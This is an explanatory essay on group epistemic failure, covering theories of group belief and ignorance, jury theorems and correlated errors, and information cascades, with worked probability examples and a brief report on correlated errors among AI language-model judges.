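# Can Groups Fail to Understand Their Own Situation? Group Epistemic Failure, Herding and Institutional Blind Spots

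## What does it mean for a group to misunderstand its own situation?

Group epistemic failure occurs when a group does not form, or does not act on, the understanding of its situation that the evidence available to its members supports. Psychologists, economists, sociologists and philosophers have studied it in groups as different as juries, company boards, scientific fields, intelligence services and financial markets. It is puzzling when the members are competent, since the mistakes of an incompetent group need no special explanation.

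In an invented example, a chemist at a town's water company finds in March that nitrate in the largest of its four wells has been rising for two years and will probably pass the legal limit by autumn. She enters the figures in the monthly quality file, as she always does, but the planners do not read that file. They spend the spring negotiating a ten-year contract to supply a new housing estate from the same well, and the board approves it unanimously in June. In October the well has to close. Nobody lied, and the chemist and the planners each did their own jobs competently. The chemist assumed the planners knew about the nitrate, and they assumed that someone would have said so if anything were wrong with the well. Until someone else opened the file, her reading was a private signal, which is evidence that one person has and others cannot see directly.

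The company knew about the nitrate in one sense, because an employee had measured it and written it down, but not in another, because the people who signed the contract had never heard of it. Sandy Berger, national security adviser to President Clinton, made a similar remark about the attacks of 11 September 2001: "the F.B.I. didn't know what it did know." In *Group Knowledge Versus Group Rationality*, Goldman (2004) takes "the F.B.I." here to refer to two things. One is the whole body of agents, some of whom, in places such as Minneapolis and Phoenix, knew that certain future hijackers were taking flying lessons. The other is the set of officials in Washington with the authority to decide, who did not know.

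### What a group's belief consists of

Philosophers have two main accounts of what it is for a group to believe something. On the summative account, a group believes what all or most of its members believe, and talk of the group's opinion is shorthand for theirs. People usually mean this when they say that teenagers like a certain app. The account appeals mainly because it doesn't assume that a group is anything beyond its members.

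It runs into trouble with groups that must reach connected decisions. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
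| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority is inconsistent even though each judge is consistent, a problem lawyers call the doctrinal paradox. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem is general. As Goldman sets out their result, no procedure can accept every consistent set of individual judgements, give every member's judgement the same weight, apply the same rule to every proposition, and always return collective judgements that are complete and consistent. To stay consistent, a court will sometimes have to take a position that most of its judges reject.

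That is the main argument for non-summative accounts, on which a group can have a position of its own. In *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, List calls such a position a corporate attitude and reserves it for groups that count as agents, which are organised so that they have goals, beliefs about their surroundings, and the capacity to act on both. Such a group's beliefs are the states of the organisation that guide its actions as beliefs guide a person's. Most members need not share them. For example, a country may act on what its intelligence services have found out, even if most citizens have never thought about it.

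Margaret Gilbert holds that a group believes something if and only if its members are jointly committed to believing it as a body, so that each can rebuke another for breaking the commitment (*Social Epistemology*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Pettigrew (2022), in *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, describes a hiring committee that fits this definition. Its three members all rank the same candidate third out of four, but they agree to present him as the best because nobody ranked him last.

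Jennifer Lackey objects that Gilbert's account makes group belief too easy to choose. Her example, as Pettigrew retells it, is a tobacco company whose executives have all seen conclusive evidence that cigarette smoke contains carcinogens. For the good of the firm, they agree to adopt the joint view that it does not. On Gilbert's account, the company now believes that smoke is free of carcinogens and is not lying when it tells the public so, which Lackey finds absurd. On her own account, a group believes something only if a significant percentage of its operative members believe it and their combined reasons are not substantively incoherent. Pettigrew offers a counterexample to her account, a scientific field in which everyone accepts a theory, half for its simplicity and half for its explanatory power, and each half denies the other's reasons. The field funds, teaches and hires as if it accepted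 the theory, and it seems odd to deny that it does.

Diagnosing failure doesn't require choosing one of these accounts. The water company is interesting because the accounts lead to different conclusions about it. Its employees' combined knowledge included the nitrate, but the position on which the company acted did not.

The idea of a group belief applies less clearly to nations and markets than to committees. A committee has a list of members, a procedure and minutes, so we can tell what position it took and when. List counts states among the groups that can be agents, but a country's name can refer to either its state or its population. Pettigrew compares "Russia believed Rasputin was evil", which is about most Russians in 1916, with "Russia believed Germany's demands would be less severe" at the Brest-Litovsk peace talks of 1917, which is about a few diplomats. He recommends that people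 stop using such sentences where a listener may misunderstand them.

Markets have the opposite difficulty, because they produce a precise figure that nobody holds as a belief. List's example is a market in bets that pay one dollar if a candidate wins. A trader who puts the chance at 60 per cent will pay up to 60 cents, so observers can read the price as the market's degree of belief. But traders also buy and sell on guesses about what other traders think, and no one acts on the price on the market's behalf. Saying that a market misunderstood something can only mean that its prices departed from what the traders' evidence supported.

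### Four conditions that look alike from outside

The philosopher Rik Peels uses "ignorance" to mean the absence of a true belief. In *How We Fail to Know*, Schwenkenbecher (2022) applies this sense to groups. She distinguishes first-order ignorance, in which members lack a true belief about the world, from higher-order ignorance, in which they lack true beliefs about what other members believe. This lets us distinguish several conditions that all end with the well closing in October.

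Sometimes no one in the group knows the relevant fact, as would be the case if the laboratory had never sampled the well. Schwenkenbecher calls this fully shared ignorance, and it covers very different states of mind. Peels distinguishes six varieties of ignorance, according to *Ignorance*, a review of his 2023 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A person may believe the opposite, suspend judgement, be undecided, or never have considered something they would accept at once. The other two varieties are deep ignorance, in which a person has not considered the matter and would need more evidence to form a view, and complete ignorance, in which they lack the concepts or abilities to consider it. A water company in 1750 would have been completely ignorant of nitrate, so its ignorance would not have been a failure, unlike that of a modern company that skipped its sampling.

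A group can also fail to act on what some of its members know, as in the first version of the case. How much harm this does depends on the task. Schwenkenbecher points out that two people meeting at a café both need to know which café, whereas a choir can perform with several singers missing. In an organisation, the harm also depends on who is ignorant. Forty well-informed technicians make no difference to a contract if the person who signs it is uninformed.

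In the third condition, most members know, but do not know that the others know. Everyone can know something without its being common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student has heard that the instructor will be late, but each may think she is the only one who has heard. Then one student says so aloud. Nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but each student now knows that the others know, knows that the others know that she knows, and so on without end. A fact is common knowledge when all of these levels of knowledge hold.

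Some joint actions depend on common knowledge. List uses a standard puzzle about two generals on two hilltops who will win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may catch. The first general sends a plan but cannot tell whether it arrived. The second sends a confirmation but cannot tell whether that arrived. However many times the messenger gets through, one general is always unsure whether the last message arrived, and since neither will attack without certainty, neither attacks. Few groups need this much, so Schwenkenbecher works with a weaker notion, public knowledge, in which most members know something and most know that it is widely known.

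A well-informed group can still go wrong where that second layer is missing. In Schwenkenbecher's example, most parents know that a few unvaccinated children do no harm so long as enough others have the vaccine (for measles, 93 to 95 per cent), but each parent wrongly thinks that hardly anyone else has noticed. Each then has a reason to skip the vaccine and rely on other children having it, and immunity in the population collapses. Pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group misjudge what most members think, is a related failure. If the water company sends the nitrate figures to each director separately, the directors may not know that the others have seen them. Reading the figures out at a board meeting would avoid this.

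Last, a group may be wrong while believing it is well informed. Suppose the directors had commissioned a survey of the wells from consultants who used three-year-old samples. The directors would then hold a false belief for what look like good reasons, and they would have stopped asking. They would have a blind spot, a matter on which a group is wrong or ignorant without recognising it. The opposite case is a group whose members all know that none of them knows how to solve their problem. Schwenkenbecher calls that state "especially disheartening", but it gives people a reason to investigate, which a blind spot does not. Whether anyone could detect a blind spot before events reveal it is a separate question.

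Real groups are often in several of these conditions at once. The water company had a member who knew and a board with a blind spot. Peels and Lagewaard (2025), in *Group Ignorance*, allow for such mixtures by requiring of any account that some members may be more ignorant than others, that group ignorance should come in degrees, and that at least in some cases it should be more than the sum of individual ignorance. Peels ties the group's ignorance to its influential or operative members. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that this suits one of Peels's main examples, white ignorance (philosophers' term for a kind of ignorance about racial matters), because white people as a whole are not a structured group with members who act for it. Nations raise the same difficulty.

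### Judging by the evidence of the time

A group can be wrong without having failed. If a tanker had overturned beside the well in September and poisoned it, the board's confidence in June would have turned out false, but nobody could have faulted the board for that. If the nitrate had instead fallen back over the summer for some unrelated reason, the contract would have worked out well by luck, and the company would still have failed in June.

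According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lackey holds that a group's belief is not justified if something would make it insufficiently probable once the members had disclosed all their relevant evidence to one another and reasoned about it properly. This gives a usable test for any group, whether a space agency or a water company. The group failed if what it believed or did differs from what its members would have concluded at the time had they pooled their evidence.

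The test has two difficulties. The first is deciding what evidence counts as available. Evidence that a member held clearly counts. Evidence that nobody held, but that somebody had the job of collecting, seems to count too; Schwenkenbecher draws on the philosopher Gideon Rosen's view that people have duties to ask questions, take careful notes and stop to think. Beyond that, the verdict gets weaker the further the evidence is from what anyone actually had. The second difficulty is that full disclosure is an ideal. Nobody in a large agency can read everything, and the reports on flying lessons stand out partly because everyone now knows what happened later.

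People who have learned an outcome overestimate how predictable it was beforehand, an error psychologists call hindsight bias. Outcome bias is a separate error, in which people judge the quality of a decision by how it turned out. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave undergraduates descriptions of medical decisions and monetary gambles, together with the results. The students understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision-maker, so the result should have made no difference. Yet across five studies they rated the thinking as better, or the decision-maker as more competent, when things had gone well. The first study had only 20 participants. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) reports a preregistered replication of it with 692 participants, which found the same bias.

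Both errors are a serious problem for this subject, because almost every famous case of group epistemic failure is famous for ending in disaster, and investigators know the outcome before they start. Groups that reasoned just as badly but avoided disaster are seldom investigated, so it is difficult to say how often the habits an inquiry condemns do any harm.

The test also separates misunderstanding from conflict of interest. Lackey's tobacco executives understood their situation and gained by denying it. Given all the evidence, they would do the same again, whereas the water board would have cancelled the contract. More information also wouldn't help a group in which each member sees what is happening but does better by letting others bear the burden of fixing it, because the problem is one of incentives.

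People sometimes misunderstand their situation because they arrange not to find out. Pettigrew imagines a host pouring a guest a drink from the fridge as a text message arrives warning that one of the bottles contains white spirit. The host does not open the message to see which, so he is ignorant but still liable. A company can do this on a larger scale by designing its reporting lines so that bad news never reaches anyone who would have to act. Lawyers call this wilful blindness. Such a company does misunderstand its situation, but on purpose, and an outsider may find it very hard to tell this from an innocent misunderstanding.

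### The objection that only individuals fail

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of groups as knowing or missing things. Szigeti (2014), in *Why Change the Subject?*, holds this view but grants that groups can have attitudes that no member has, and that these can be irrational although every member is rational. His example is a tenure committee of three that requires excellence in research, teaching and service. Each member thinks the candidate falls short on one criterion, a different one in each case. Every criterion therefore passes by two votes to one, and a committee that votes criterion by criterion awards tenure to a candidate all three members would have rejected.

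Szigeti denies that the committee reasons, or bears any responsibility beyond that of its members. His opponents reply that a committee can keep itself consistent by choosing the right voting procedure. Szigeti asks who chooses it. If a university administrator imposes the procedure, an individual has made the committee consistent. If the members vote on it, the same question arises about the procedure for that vote, and so on without end. He thinks groups go wrong because individuals fail to consider how their views will combine with other people's. The individuals are sometimes to blame for this, but in other cases nobody is.

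This is a strong argument about responsibility, but others reject its starting point. Brown, in *Group excuse from blameless ignorance*, assumes that governments and companies are morally responsible agents and asks when they may plead ignorance. For example, a government might say that it did not know how infectious a new coronavirus variant was. The test for failure compares what the members' evidence supported with what the group went on to believe or do. The result is the same whether or not the group has a mind, so the test can be applied without settling this dispute.

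Investigators who accept Szigeti's view also don't have to go back to studying people one at a time. Goldman traces the F.B.I.'s ignorance to its system for passing field reports to Washington and pooling information from many sources, and he doesn't need to show that any single agent reasoned badly. In the water company, the chemist measured correctly and the planners negotiated competently. If an individual failed there, it was whoever could have sent the monthly file to planning and did not think of it, and investigators can identify that person only by tracing how information moved through the company.

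## When should many competent people judge better than one?

The usual reason for expecting a group to judge better than its members is a theorem about majority votes between two options, one of which is correct. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published it in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it with two assumptions. The first is that every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half. The second is that the voters' errors are independent, so learning that one voter is wrong doesn't change the probability that another is. Under these assumptions, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right than the majority of a smaller one, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

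If three voters are each independently right with probability 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648. For larger groups, this probability is likewise the sum of the probabilities of every result in which more than half the votes are correct.

| Number of voters | Majority right, if each voter is right with probability 0.6 | Majority right, if each voter is right with probability 0.4 |
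|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The votes behave like tosses of a biased coin. Out of 101 voters, about 61 will be right on average, and chance will rarely bring that number below the 51 needed for a majority. In the last column, each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, so the same effect works in reverse and adding voters makes the group almost certain to be wrong. Someone who guesses is right half the time, so voters who do worse must be misled by something, such as a question that invites a common mistake.

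Voters need not be equally competent for a large group to judge well. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) cites proofs that, under mild conditions, the majority of a group of independent voters becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, provided the voters' average probability of being right is above one half. But adding people can make a small group less accurate. If an expert who is right with probability 0.9 votes with two colleagues who are each right with probability 0.6, the majority is right with probability 0.79. It would take dozens of such colleagues, all making independent errors, to do better than the expert alone.

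### How correlated errors shrink a group

Independence is much harder to satisfy than competence. It is easiest to see what its absence costs with estimates instead of votes. Suppose n people each estimate the nitrate level in a well, and the group takes the average. Their errors are zero on average, each has variance σ², and the correlation between any two people's errors is r. The variance of the sum of the errors has n terms of σ², one for each person, and n(n − 1) terms of rσ², one for each ordered pair of different people. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

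σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m people with independent errors has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent people who would do as well as the actual group:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 100 people and a correlation of 0.2, this is 100/20.8, or about 4.8. For 1,000 people, it is 4.98. The number never exceeds 1/r, which is 5 here, because averaging cancels the part of the error particular to each person but not the part they all share.

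*A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2012) derived the same expression and ceiling for a decision-maker who combines probabilities from equally good experts. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) had already found that such upper bounds "tend to be remarkably low".

With votes, the average correlation is only a rough guide, because how people depend on one another also matters. In a well-known model, each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability. Suppose everyone, including the leader, would be right with probability 0.6 on their own, and each voter copies the leader one time in five. When the leader is wrong, only 48 per cent of the others can be expected to vote correctly (0.8 × 0.6), so a very large electorate gets it wrong too and is right only as often as the leader. Yet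 the correlation between any two followers is just 0.04, which, by the formula, would equal as many as 25 independent opinions. If each voter copied the leader one time in ten, 54 per cent would still be right when the leader was wrong, and a large enough electorate would hardly ever err. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) mentions known limits on positive correlation below which majorities still outperform individuals, so some dependence is harmless.

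### Where the correlation comes from

People can make the same mistakes without ever meeting. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that their votes will still be correlated if they have common causes. The voters may have heard the same witness, learned the same concepts and methods, or sat in the same hot and noisy room. If a hundred doctors read the same X-ray, a flaw in it can mislead all of them. If each ran a separate test on the patient, their errors would be much closer to independent, unless they all used the same faulty equipment.

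Suppose that in three trials out of four the evidence points the right way, and each juror is right with probability 0.7. In the fourth, a convincing witness is lying, and each juror is right with probability 0.3. Over all trials a juror is right with probability 0.6, as in the middle column of the table. But a jury of 11 is now right with probability 0.71 instead of 0.75, and a jury of 101 with probability 0.75 instead of 0.98. Adding more jurors doesn't help, because a large jury is almost always wrong when the witness lies. This is an instance of a revised jury theorem by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, in which larger groups still do better, but even an infinitely large group is right only as often as the evidence points the right way.

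Considering each kind of trial separately is unlikely to rescue the original theorem, because its assumptions of independence and competence are rarely plausible together. In trials with a convincing liar as a witness, jurors' errors may well be independent, since the presence of a liar no longer varies, but the jurors are not right more than half the time. They could plausibly average better than that over many different cases, but then common causes like the lying witness vary, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

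Experts who look at different evidence may also agree for poor reasons. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) models the correlation between two judges' opinions as depending on five things: the number of cues, how strongly the cues are correlated with one another, how far the judges differentiate between the cues, the weight they give each, and how consistently they apply those weights. The correlation between the cues was central. For example, if one consultant predicts nitrate from fertiliser sales and another from the number of cattle, their predictions are not fully independent, because both figures rise and fall with the intensity of local farming.

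Training and selection also make experts' judgements less independent. Economists who learned the same models will tend to leave out the same things, and a committee that appoints people who impress its existing members will tend to appoint people who think as they do. Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, looked for dependence in every study in a large database of expert judgements kept at TU Delft. Correlations between experts were more common than correlations between one expert's own answers. In studies with correlations, statistical models that allowed for them forecast better than models that did not.

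The effective number of judges is easiest to measure when they all answer the same long list of questions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine AI language models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Over 1,000 questions, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. The models' majority was right 72 per cent of the time, against about 94 per cent for independent judges with the same individual error rates on questions of the same difficulty. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong in 9 per cent of cases, whereas independent judges would have been unanimously wrong in about 0.02 per cent. Unanimity is therefore much weaker evidence when the judges have a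 lot in common.

When Kohli kept only the most accurate model from each developer as judges, the effective number fell to 1.9, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard questions. Ten human annotators had a higher effective number, between 4.0 and 5.8 on Kohli's three sets of questions. But that estimate is probably too high, because it draws ten answers at random from the pool for each question and so misses anything that particular people have in common.

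Low correlation between members' errors is not always worth pursuing, though. Discussing a case before voting usually makes members think more alike, which raises this correlation, but it also lets each of them hear more of the evidence. A group that forbade discussion to keep its members' errors independent might simply leave them less informed.

### Voting on reasons and conclusions

A jury that gives only a verdict answers a single question, but many groups also have to give reasons. In the contract case, most of the three judges agreed that there was a contract and most agreed that it was breached, but most rejected liability. Philosophers call the general problem the discursive dilemma. The defendant is liable if the court votes on the premises and derives the verdict from them, but not if it votes on the verdict directly.

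Judges who are competent on every question of fact and make no mistakes of logic can still, as a group, get one kind of verdict wrong almost every time if they vote on it directly instead of on the premises. Suppose the defendant is liable, and 101 judges are each right about each of the two premises with probability 0.6, with all their errors independent. A judge will find the defendant liable only if she accepts both premises, which has probability 0.36, so a direct vote will almost certainly clear the defendant. If the judges vote on the premises instead, the majority is right about each with probability 0.98 and about both with probability 0.96. When the defendant is not liable, voting directly on the verdict does slightly better.

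### Whether group rationality needs rational members

*The Independence Thesis*, by Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks, generalises from cases like these. It examines the claim that rational individuals can form irrational groups and that rational groups can consist of irrational individuals. "Independence" here means that rules for good individual reasoning do not determine what makes a good group, or the reverse. It does not refer to the independence of people's errors.

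Their proofs use a model of inquiry that fits, among other things, doctors choosing between treatments. Each doctor treats one patient after another, sees how her own patients and those of certain colleagues respond, and uses some method to choose the next treatment. No treatment always works or always fails. The standard of rationality, which has four versions, is that her probability of choosing a best treatment should approach 1 as she treats more patients.

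| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Convergent in isolation | A doctor using the method succeeds when working alone |
| Group convergent in isolation | Everyone succeeds in a group that uses all the methods in a given set and no others |
| Universally convergent | A doctor using the method succeeds whatever methods her colleagues use |
| Group universally convergent | Everyone using the methods in a given set succeeds, whatever outsiders do, provided the users are all in contact through one another |

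Under the two isolation criteria, both halves of the claim are true. For example, a doctor might usually give the treatment that has worked best so far, but pick one at random for her nth patient with probability 1/n. If she works alone, she never stops experimenting, because the expected number of random choices, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit, and she eventually finds the best treatment. If a colleague shares results with her, she has twice as much evidence, so it seems reasonable to experiment less, and she cuts the probability to 1/n². But the expected number of random choices is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which stays below about 1.64 however many patients she treats. If her colleague reasons in the same way and the best treatment happens to fail early on, both may abandon it for good.

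Suppose each doctor in a group has a favourite treatment, which she gives to her nth patient with probability 1/n. Otherwise she gives whatever has worked best so far. A doctor working alone can easily get stuck on an inferior treatment, because she never tries anything else. But if every treatment is somebody's favourite, they all get a fair trial, the results spread from colleague to colleague, and everyone ends up using a treatment that no other beats.

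The first half fails under the stricter criteria. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues prove that if every member's method is universally convergent, the group's set of methods is too. The second half still holds, since the doctors with favourites still succeed as a group. Whether rational people can form an irrational group therefore depends on whether being rational includes being able to cope with any colleagues, which is a demanding requirement. The proofs also concern only the very long run, so a method can pass all these tests and still take centuries to find the right treatment.

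Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, accept that rational individuals can form an irrational group and that irrational individuals can form a rational one, but they doubt that the second possibility explains much about real groups. They find the first unsurprising, since nothing coordinates people's separate choices for the common good, but think it would be a strange coincidence if people's mistakes regularly helped everyone else. Their main example is the information cascade, in which people rationally follow earlier choices and so keep their own evidence from the group. In experiments, many people stick to their own evidence instead, which researchers have usually treated as an error that happens to benefit others. Rich and Liu compare this to cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each person gains by acting selfishly but all do better if nobody does. Biologists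 and economists found reasons why cooperation might be advantageous, rather than simply calling it a mistake.

This warning is sensible and applies to the doctors with favourites. Philip Kitcher has argued that scientists who care more about credit than truth may spread themselves usefully across rival theories, and wanting credit is not irrational. But Rich and Liu also say that the definition of rationality should be loosened until it fits the behaviour, at least as a first attempt at explanation. If the definition is loose enough, almost no one will count as irrational, and examples of the second half of the thesis will look rare whatever people are like.

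*Optimizing Individual and Collective Reliability* (Daoust, 2022) gives an example in which a jury becomes less accurate when one juror becomes more accurate. The example concerns only how often people are right, so it does not depend on how one defines rationality. Two ordinary jurors are each right in three cases out of five. An erratic juror is right in only two, but the other two disagree with each other in both, so her vote decides them and the majority is right in four cases. She then adopts more orthodox methods and is right in three. Two of these are new successes, but neither changes the verdict, because the other jurors are both wrong in one case and both right in the other. She also gets wrong a case that her vote used to decide correctly, so the majority is now right in only three.

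Daoust grants that five cases prove little, so he also gives a version with probabilities. Ordinary problems make up 65 per cent of the total. Ordinary jurors are right 99 per cent of the time on these problems and 50 per cent on the rest, while erratic jurors are right 10 per cent of the time on ordinary problems and 90 per cent on the rest. Five ordinary jurors reach the right verdict about 82.5 per cent of the time. Replacing two of them with erratic jurors raises this to about 91 per cent, although an erratic juror alone is right only 38 per cent of the time. Daoust assumes that the jurors vote independently within each type of problem. Across all problems, however, the ordinary jurors' errors have a correlation of about 0.37, because they all do worse on the same problems. Erratic jurors improve the group's verdicts because their errors have a correlation of about −0.48 with those of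 ordinary jurors.

Daoust argues that the erratic juror may not be able to tell which problems are ordinary, and so when to use orthodox methods and when to use her own. Whoever appoints the jury has a similar difficulty, because a juror's poor overall record doesn't show whether she tends to be right where the others go wrong or is just a bad juror. To find out, they would need her record on the cases that the others get wrong.

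## Can people who reason well copy one another into error?

People often decide one after another and know what those before them chose, unlike voters in a secret ballot. Earlier choices reveal something about the evidence behind them, so it is sensible to take them into account. In two economic models from 1992, doing so can lead a whole population to the wrong answer even if everyone reasons perfectly.

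Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives the example of 100 people who choose in turn between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows there is a 51 per cent chance that A is better. Each person also has a private signal, and all the signals are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of them favour B, but the one person whose signal favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's signal cancels out the first person's, so she relies on the 51 per cent and goes to A too. This is the best choice she can make for herself, but she would have made it whichever signal she had. The third person therefore learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position as she was. All 100 people end up at A, although their signals together make it practically certain that B is better. If the second person had followed her own signal, the third would have known about it, and the crowd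 would have gone to B.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch independently reached a similar result in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). In an information cascade, people follow earlier choices regardless of their own private signals. Cascades are one cause of herding, which means convergence on the same choice or belief because people respond to one another. Another cause is concern for reputation, but in these models nobody cares what others think of them.

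### A cascade step by step

Suppose 100 managers of water companies decide in turn whether to buy a new nitrate filter, which at the start is as likely to work as not. Each manager runs a private trial that gives the right answer two times in three, and errors in different trials are independent. She can see which earlier managers bought the filter but not their trial results. If the evidence is evenly balanced, she goes by her own trial.

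A favourable result is twice as likely when the filter works as when it does not, so each one doubles the odds that the filter works, and each unfavourable result halves them. In the table, the filter does not work, but the first two trials happen to be favourable and the other 98 are unfavourable.

| Manager | Her own trial | Earlier choices | Trials she can infer or has run | Odds that the filter works | Her choice |
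|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | favourable | none | 1 for | 2 to 1 | buys |
| 2 | favourable | 1 bought | 2 for | 4 to 1 | buys |
| 3 | unfavourable | 2 bought | 2 for, 1 against | 2 to 1 | buys |
| 4 | unfavourable | 3 bought | 2 for, 1 against | 2 to 1 | buys |
| 100 | unfavourable | 99 bought | 2 for, 1 against | 2 to 1 | buys |

The third manager knows that the first followed her own trial, because she had nothing else to go on. The second must also have had a favourable result, since an unfavourable one would have left her with a tie and she would not have bought. Two favourable trials outweigh the third manager's one, so she buys. The fourth manager can work out that the third would have bought whatever her trial showed, so she learns nothing from the third purchase. She and everyone after her weigh the same two trials against their own.

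If the first two managers make different choices, their trials cancel out and the third chooses as if she were first. The managers can therefore be taken in pairs. Both trials in a pair are right with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, both are wrong with probability 1/9, and they disagree with probability 4/9. A cascade starts at the first pair that agrees, so it is wrong with probability 1/9 divided by 5/9, or 1/5. By the time ten managers have chosen, a cascade has started in 98 per cent of cases.

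A manager who ignored everyone else would be wrong one time in three, so copying helps her, but the group fails because much of its evidence goes to waste. If the managers had published their 100 results, the majority would have been wrong less than once in a thousand times. If we judge a group by what its members would have concluded from their pooled evidence, a wrong cascade is a group epistemic failure even though nobody made a mistake in reasoning.

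The result depends on how people settle ties. Bikhchandani and colleagues (1992) assume that a person whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin. The second manager may then buy despite an unfavourable trial, which makes two purchases weaker evidence, but a third manager with an unfavourable trial still faces odds of 5 to 4 that the filter works. The first two managers now both choose correctly with probability 5/9 and both choose wrongly with probability 2/9, so the herd is wrong with probability 2/7, up from 1/5 when the second manager follows their own trial in a tie. For signals that are right with probability p, the probability of a correct cascade is p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)].

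Giving one person better information can also make the others worse off. Suppose everyone knows that the first manager's trial is slightly more reliable than the others. The second manager then copies the first even if her own trial was unfavourable, so the cascade rests on one trial instead of two and is wrong almost one time in three. It may therefore be best for the best-informed person to choose last. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in inverse order of seniority. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reports that U.S. Navy courts still do something similar.

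### Why cascades are fragile

The hundredth manager has watched 99 others buy the filter, but she knows that their purchases reflect the results of only two trials. Suppose a laboratory publishes one unfavourable test, no more reliable than a single manager's trial. A manager whose own trial was unfavourable then has two results for the filter and two against, so she goes by her own trial and does not buy. Three such refusals in a row would start a cascade of refusals.

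An information cascade does not become harder to overturn as more people join it, unlike conformity that people enforce by punishing dissent. Occasional public information can help correct a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated in 1992 that when private signals are right three times in four and there is no public information, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade with probability 0.81. An average of one public signal per 1,000 people raises this to 0.86, and an average of ten raises it to 0.98. But public information released before anyone has chosen can do harm, because a weak early report may start a cascade by itself. They suggest that health authorities should be cautious about announcing weak findings, such as the early reports that oat bran lowers cholesterol.

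They cite a village in New Mexico as a possible case of a wrong cascade that broke. The share of 84 growers there planting a hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60 per cent in 1947, then fell to 3 per cent two years later. The new corn yielded three times as much as the old, but the villagers had decided that it tasted worse. This is weak evidence for the theory, because people who have grown and eaten a crop have learned much more about it than they could from one noisy signal.

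Fragility also requires people to realise how little evidence a herd contains. A naive manager who treated each of the 99 purchases as the result of a separate trial would put the odds that the filter works at 2⁹⁹ to 1, and one unfavourable test would make no practical difference to her. The economists Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin have modelled people who, like her, assume that everyone before them acted only on private evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in their survey that such people give far too much weight to the earliest choices and can become highly confident of something false.

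Aislinn Bohren's model allows for smaller mistakes of the same kind. Some people in the model can't see what others chose, so their choices keep adding fresh evidence, and everyone else has to guess how common such people are. If the guess is roughly right, those who can see others' choices eventually choose correctly. If they think independent choices are much more common than they are, they may become certain of the wrong answer. If they think almost everyone is copying, a few contrary choices are always enough to make them doubt, so they never settle on an answer. The naive herd, which overestimates independence, is much more dangerous for a group because it becomes more confident as it grows and later evidence can't easily correct it.

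### What prevents a cascade

A cascade can happen only if there is a limit on how strong any one person's evidence can be. The filter trials can only double or halve the odds, so once earlier choices shift the odds by more than that, no trial result can change a decision. Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen proved in 2000 that a population is sure to learn the truth eventually if and only if there is no such limit. Without one, somebody will eventually get a signal strong enough to break with a wrong herd, however large, and others will understand why.

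This is less reassuring than it sounds. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out in their survey that no data could distinguish a world in which overwhelming evidence is extremely rare from one in which it never occurs. They also show that learning stops if evidence costs anything to collect. If the filter trials cost money, the second manager has no reason to run one, since even the worst result would only cancel out the first manager's evidence. She and everyone after her copy the first manager, so the whole industry relies on one trial.

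Finer choices help for a different reason. If each manager had to publish her estimate of the probability that the filter works, the first would say 2/3, the second 4/5, and the third, after her unfavourable trial, 2/3 again. The drop would reveal her result. A choice between buying and not buying is too coarse to do this, because managers with very different degrees of confidence may all buy.

Adding only a few more options can make things worse, though. In an example from the survey, the truth is 0 or 1, signals are right with probability 0.7, and each person's loss is the square of the distance between their answer and the truth. If people can answer only 0 or 1, the first person follows her signal and reveals it. If 1/2 is also allowed, she chooses that, because her loss is then a certain 0.25, compared with an average of 0.3 if she follows her signal. Everyone else does the same and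 nobody learns anything. With five evenly spaced answers, the typical error of the eventual herd falls from 0.5 to less than 0.2. But when signals are right only 51 per cent of the time, 49 answers are no better than three.

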